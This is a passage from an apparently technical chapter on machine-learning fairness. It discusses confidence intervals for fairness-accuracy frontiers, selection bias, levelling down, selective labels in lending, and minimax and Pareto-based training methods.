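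Cotter and colleagues used larger neural networks than Adult and COMPAS needed, to show overfitting. In a separate test on artificial data, their method's benefit was smallest for linear models and grew with the size of the network. They didn't compare their method with the simpler remedy of training on all the data with a slightly stricter limit. On Adult, where the one-dataset model missed its target by 0.011, this remedy might have worked as well.

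### Confidence intervals for a frontier

The error rate and the fairness gap at each point on a measured frontier are both estimates, so both have sampling error. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluate one model on two samples of COMPAS test data and get visibly different curves. One curve looks clearly worse for accuracies between 62% and 66%, and a reader who didn't know that both came from the same model might conclude that one training method was inferior.

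Taufiq and colleagues put confidence intervals around the best achievable frontier. They train one loss-conditional network, which covers many penalty weights, and measure its accuracy and gap on data held out from training. For each weight, they calculate a lower bound on accuracy and an upper bound on the gap. If both bounds hold, the network has at least that accuracy and at most that gap, so the best achievable gap at that accuracy can't be larger than the upper bound.

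Suppose the lender measures B's error as 0.14 and its gap as 0.12 on the sample of 2,000 and 200 people. If each bound has a 2.5% risk of being wrong, the lender can be about 95% confident that B's true error is at most 0.155 and its true gap is at most 0.19. If both bounds hold, the frontier's error at a gap of 0.19 is at most 0.155, however badly B was trained.

A lower bound is harder to find, because a better model may exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues estimate how far their network is from the frontier by training a few ordinary networks separately. If any of these does better, they lower the bound to include it. They used two extra networks for each frontier and had to lower the bound for only two of 12 frontiers, both on the Adult dataset. This check is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the bound is correct, since the extra networks could share the first network's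 weakness.

They held out a tenth of each dataset and used the 95% confidence intervals to judge trade-offs from other methods on tabular, image and text data. The table gives the share of each method's results within the interval and the share above it, where some other model can probably do better.

| Method | Within the interval | Probably improvable |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained separately with a penalty | 98% | 2% |
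| Linear penalty | 85% | 14% |
| Reductions approach | 79% | 21% |
| Post-processing | 65% | 35% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 51% | 45% |

So most of the differences between methods were too small to separate from chance. The weak result for post-processing doesn't overturn the findings of Cruz and Hardt, because they selected the most accurate of many models before adjusting it, while here a different post-processing method started from a single network. The guarantee covers one accuracy level at a time, so if a developer reads 20 levels off the same chart, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be well above 5%.

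### Why the best-looking points disappoint

Developers usually evaluate many models, discard the dominated ones and choose from the rest, which favours models that scored well on the test data partly by chance.

Suppose the lender has 20 equally accurate models, each with a true gap of 0.10, and measures each gap with a standard error of 0.037. If the measurement errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 0.03 on average, and there is an 84% chance that at least one model appears to meet a limit of 0.05. On new applicants, that model's gap will still be 0.10. In practice, the lender tests all 20 models on the same sample, so the errors are correlated and the effect is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.065, still well below the true gap.

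The same selection happens when someone adjusts cutoffs on the test data to draw a frontier. Chai and colleagues point out that post-processing can reach some combinations of true and false positive rates on both training and test data, but others on only one of the two. A frontier drawn from test data can therefore include trade-offs that no adjustment fitted beforehand would have achieved.

Using separate data to choose and to measure removes this bias. To estimate the ideal frontier, Sharma and colleagues set the group cutoffs on one part of the data and measure the error and the gap on another. They also bound the bias in the cutoffs. In the earlier example, where 40% of applicants are in group 0, setting the cutoffs on 1,000 people at λ = 0.096 would bias group 0's cutoff by less than 0.01.

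A fresh test set removes the selection bias but not the sampling error. With 200 people in the smaller group, even a measured gap of zero doesn't show with 95% confidence that the true gap is below 0.05. That would take about 300 people in the smaller group and ten times as many in the larger one. If the measured gap is 0.025, the smaller group needs about 1,200. A lender with fewer applicants can combine several months of decisions if neither the model nor the applicants have changed much.

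All these calculations assume that the test data represent future applicants. A lender's data often don't, because the lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. Kilbertus gives the example of an earlier policy that rejected everybody from one group, which leaves no repayment data for that group. The lender can still compare acceptance rates, but it can't measure equal opportunity without assumptions about the people it rejected. Collecting more data under the same policy doesn't help.

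## Can a smaller fairness gap leave every group worse off?

A model can meet its fairness limit on new people, even when the gap is measured exactly, and still be a poor choice. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group, and nobody knows how to lower either error rate. The developer can close the gap by reversing one in eight of the first group's decisions at random, which raises that group's error rate to 20%.

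| Model | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Overall error | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 points |
| With reversed decisions | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Closing a gap by harming the better-served group without helping the other is known as levelling down.

Both models are Pareto-optimal when compared on overall error and gap. Group 2's error can't go below 20%, so any model with no gap has an error of at least 20% in both groups, and none beats the second model. When the models are compared on each group's error instead, the original dominates, because it is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2.

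A penalty, a constraint and a frontier search can each select the levelled model or one partway to it. With a penalty, raising group 1's error by one point adds half a point to the overall error and takes one point off the gap, which improves the training objective whenever λ exceeds 0.5. In general, the threshold for λ is the better-served group's share of the population, so a smaller λ is enough to harm a smaller group. A constraint of ε = 0.05 gives errors of 15% and 20%, and a frontier search returns the whole range of models from the original to the levelled one. Better optimisation doesn't help, because these models are correct solutions to the problem as written.

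### When the frontier includes harm to both groups

Group 2 lost nothing in this example. It can lose too if the classifier can't tell the groups apart. Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when this happens. (Kyohei Okumura joined them for the version published in 2026.) They keep the errors of the two groups, e_r for red and e_b for blue, as separate objectives alongside the gap. One pair of errors beats another, marked with a prime, when

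$$e_r\le e_r',\qquad e_b\le e_b',\qquad |e_r-e_b|\le|e_r'-e_b'|,$$

with at least one inequality strict. Their frontier consists of the attainable pairs that no other pair beats. It therefore has a place for people who care about the average error, for people who care about the worse-off group, and for people who care only about equality.

The shape of this frontier depends on the classifier's inputs. The inputs are *group-balanced* if red has the lower error under the classifier that is best for red, and blue has the lower error under the one that is best for blue. The frontier is then the ordinary Pareto frontier over the two errors, so a smaller gap never justifies raising both errors. The inputs are *group-skewed* if the same group has the lower error under both classifiers. The frontier then usually continues past the ordinary one to the classifier with the smallest gap, and both errors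 rise along this extra stretch as the gap shrinks.

An example from the paper shows how bad this can be. Half of each group has a positive outcome, and the only input is a score, high or low, which matches the outcome for three quarters of red people and two thirds of blue people. Let t be the chance of acceptance with a high score minus the chance with a low score. Then

$$e_r=\frac12-\frac t4,\qquad e_b=\frac12-\frac t6,\qquad e_b-e_r=\frac{t}{12}.$$

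Both groups do best at t = 1, where the classifier follows the score and has error rates of 25% and 33%. The gap closes only at t = 0, where the classifier ignores the score and gets half of each group wrong. Every value of t between 0 and 1 also gives a classifier on the frontier.

If the classifier can also see group membership, it can close the gap by making worse decisions for red people alone, which leaves both groups with an error of 33%. Liang and colleagues prove that whenever the inputs reveal the group, the worse-off group keeps its lowest attainable error at every point of the frontier. Combining a strict limit on the gap with a ban on using group membership can therefore hurt the people both rules are meant to protect.

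Inputs are likely to be skewed when the data describe one group better than the other, as when hospitals keep fuller records on richer patients. Adding new inputs can restore balance. For example, frequent changes of address may indicate good credit among people with high incomes, who often move for better jobs, but bad credit among people with low incomes, who may have been evicted.

### Estimating the frontier when some outcomes are missing

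In practice, one has to estimate this frontier from a sample. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides an estimator and a test of whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative. This matters under US employment law, where even a job-related practice is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact.

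A lender, however, sees repayment only for people who received loans. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the method to such data. They first make no assumption about who received loans. They measure accuracy by each group's error rate and fairness by the difference in acceptance rates, which doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. They then fill in every missing outcome with the value that makes the current algorithm's decision correct. If an alternative algorithm still has a lower error rate in both groups and no larger difference in acceptance rates, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

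Suppose the current algorithm rejects 100 applicants with identical features. Under an earlier policy, 70 of them got loans, of whom 60 repaid and 10 defaulted. Rejecting all 100 is wrong at least 60 times, while accepting them all is wrong at most 40 times, even if all 30 people without loans would have defaulted. But if only 40 had received loans and 30 had repaid, accepting everybody could be wrong 70 times and rejecting everybody only 30 times, so the data would not show which decision makes fewer errors. The method also requires some repayments and some defaults among practically every kind of applicant, so it can't help a lender who has never lent to some kinds.

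The paper's second approach assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, those who got loans are no more likely to repay than those who didn't would be. One can then estimate the whole frontier by giving more weight to people whose features made a loan unlikely. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on interviews or other information that nobody recorded. The October 2026 draft contains no application to real data.

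Liu and colleagues also show that harm is harder to rule out when fairness and accuracy are measured differently. If the set of attainable results has no kinks, the frontier includes dominated group errors whenever any algorithm that is Pareto-optimal across groups has a nonzero gap.

### Image classifiers that got worse for everybody

Trained networks do level down. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods on CelebA by training networks to recognise traits such as glasses or a smile, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives averages over 13 traits on held-out images, with each fairness method listed below its ordinary-training baseline.

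| Training | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | Gap | Accuracy, worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one network per trait | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 | 90.1% |
| Penalty on the gap | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 | 87.9% |
| Ordinary, smaller network | 80.9% | 72.9% | 8.0 | 91.4% |
| FairMixup | 47.9% | 44.3% | 3.6 | 86.4% |
| Ordinary, one network for all traits | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 | 89.5% |
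| Reweighted examples | 67.4% | 59.7% | 7.7 | 89.1% |
| Separate outputs for each group | 75.6% | 66.1% | 9.6 | 88.9% |

The penalty cut the gap by more than two thirds, but did so by lowering the better group's true positive rate by 18 percentage points and the worse group's by 9. FairMixup, which trains on blends of images from both groups, lowered the two rates by 33 and 29 points. Readers who saw only overall accuracy and the gap would take either result for an ordinary trade-off.

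The last two methods are a partial exception. Both raised the worse group's true positive rate, and separate outputs also raised the better group's. But accuracy fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points in both groups, so whether anyone was worse off depends on how much a missed positive matters compared with a false alarm.

Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to memorisation. The network memorises its training data, so a fairness penalty or constraint has almost nothing to correct during training, as in Cotter and colleagues' experiment on COMPAS. A penalty can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network worse, perhaps by adding noise to the gradients. This explanation applies only to fairness measures that a perfect classifier satisfies, which excludes demographic parity.

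Their own remedy is to generate extra, varied training images, concentrating on whichever group currently has the lowest accuracy. With two groups, this raised the worse group's accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.4%, and the gap in true positive rates widened. With four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person has the trait, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap between the sexes in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

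### Why equalising rates usually lowers one of them

Levelling down can happen without memorisation. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that it follows from requiring equal rates while losing as little accuracy as possible. The requirement doesn't specify what the common rate should be. Changing uncertain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some, so the most accurate solution moves the two rates towards each other.

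The lender with known repayment probabilities, whose favoured group 1 makes up 60% of applicants, shows the cost of the alternative.

| Rule | Cutoffs, groups 1 and 0 | Acceptance rates | Loans per 100 applicants | Group errors | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 52.5 | 28.8% and 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Parity at the lowest error | 0.58 and 0.38 | 52.5% and 52.5% | 52.5 | 29.6% and 30.6% | 30.0% |
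| Parity by levelling up | 0.50 and 0.30 | 62.5% and 62.5% | 62.5 | 28.8% and 33.8% | 30.8% |

Levelling up, which raises group 0's acceptance rate to match group 1's, adds 2.0 points to the overall error instead of 1.2. The extra loans go to people with a 30% to 50% chance of repaying. Most of them will default, so the higher acceptance rate isn't purely a benefit to them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits. In Fairlearn, they used the reductions approach on the Adult dataset to equalize selection rates (demographic parity), true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. A reweighting method from AI Fairness 360 had the same effect. Because one group gained each time, these tests don't show that the other group's loss was unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues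 argue that the loss is avoidable, and report that their own method can help disadvantaged groups without making others worse off.

Their clearest example of needless harm is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Flagging more Black patients finds more of those cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once the false alarms become too many, a developer who still wants equal miss rates can only get them by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps no Black patient.

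Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equal rates with *minimum rate constraints*. In cancer screening, such a constraint might require the system to find at least 80% of cases in every group. Lowering a group's rate never helps meet a minimum. Someone still has to choose the minimum, as with any violation threshold, and a minimum that every group exceeds puts no limit on the gap between groups.

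### Protecting the worst-off group

*Minimax* training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

Training can minimize the highest group loss by repeatedly moving weight to the group that currently has it, much as a constraint's multiplier grows while the model violates the constraint. Harming a better-served group doesn't improve this objective, but the objective doesn't rule it out either. The two models at the start of this section tie because the highest group error is 20% in both. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro's minimax Pareto fairness (2020) breaks such ties by also requiring the model to be Pareto-optimal across groups, which leaves only the original model.

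That requirement rules out needless harm but still allows harm out of proportion to the benefit. If a third model had an error of 19% in both groups, minimax Pareto fairness would select it over the original, even though one group's error would rise from 10% to 19% while the other's fell only from 20% to 19%. VFair limits the average loss, which would count against such an exchange. Minimax training also doesn't control any particular fairness gap.

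Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, let the developer choose the fairness measure. Their method, BADR, is *bilevel*, meaning that one optimisation problem sits inside another:

$$\min_{\mu}\ \mathrm{Fair}\big(\theta(\mu)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\mu)\ \text{minimises}\ \sum_g\mu_gL_g(\theta).$$

The weights μ are non-negative and sum to one. The inner problem is to train a model on the weighted sum of the groups' losses. If every weight is positive and training finds the exact minimum, no other model can lower one group's loss without raising another's. The outer problem is to find the weights whose model has the smallest unfairness. BADR updates the model and the weights together, which avoids a full training run for every set of weights.

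The guarantee requires everyone in a group to have the same weight. The reductions approach lacks this guarantee because it weights people who repaid differently from people in the same group who defaulted. A neural network's group losses aren't convex, so BADR, like any weighted sum, may also miss models in a dent in the Pareto frontier.

To show why BADR is needed, Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict employment on three samples of census data, with men and women as the groups. They added a penalty for individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, and varied its weight. On all three samples, the penalised models moved clearly away from the Pareto frontier over the two groups' losses, so another model was at least as good for both sexes and better for one. In further experiments with seven fairness measures, BADR did better on the chosen measure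 than minimax training or balanced sampling, without lowering accuracy on test data. The evidence for BADR comes from the test results, because on training data it should do better almost by construction, since it searches a frontier that already contains the models those two methods produce.

BADR can still leave a large gap. In the example with errors of 10% and 20%, only the original model is Pareto-optimal across groups, so BADR would keep that model's ten-point gap. Liang and colleagues proved that a method of this kind can equalise the groups' errors completely if the inputs are group-balanced, because the ordinary Pareto frontier then crosses the line where the two errors are equal.

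### When equal rates matter in themselves

Some people accept a loss for everybody for the sake of equality. Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when it has no bad effects. They would see abolishing public housing as an improvement in one respect if it removed an inequality in who gets a home. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few egalitarians value only equality. Most are pluralists who also value welfare, so they can say that the levelled-down cancer system is fairer in one way but much worse overall.

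Some people outside philosophy also prefer equality. Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which 31% of subjects chose more equal payments even when another option gave everybody more. Dividing money in a laboratory is very different from diagnosing cancer, but the result is a reason not to exclude such choices from the frontier.

Biased labels give a stronger reason to look at gaps, because they distort the group errors too. Some healthcare systems use past costs as a stand-in for illness, which understates the needs of people with poor access to care. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in a group need extra help but only 20 had high costs. A program that selects only those 20 has a recorded error of zero but misses ten people who need help. A program that selects all 30 makes no mistakes but has a recorded error of 10%, so it looks dominated when the two are compared by recorded group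 errors. If the other group is equally ill and the first program selects 30% of it, the gap in selection rates would reveal the problem.

Gap measures are also appropriate when a resource is scarce. If the lender has money for only 52.5 loans per 100 applicants, it can't give more loans to one group without giving fewer to the other. The lowest-error way to reach parity moves six loans from group 1 to group 0. Both groups' error rates rise, so the original rule dominates when judged by error rates. But an applicant from group 0 who now gets a loan has gained something that an error rate doesn't measure. By contrast, correctly diagnosing a white patient takes nothing from a Black patient, unless the hospital has too few follow-up scans for everyone it flags.
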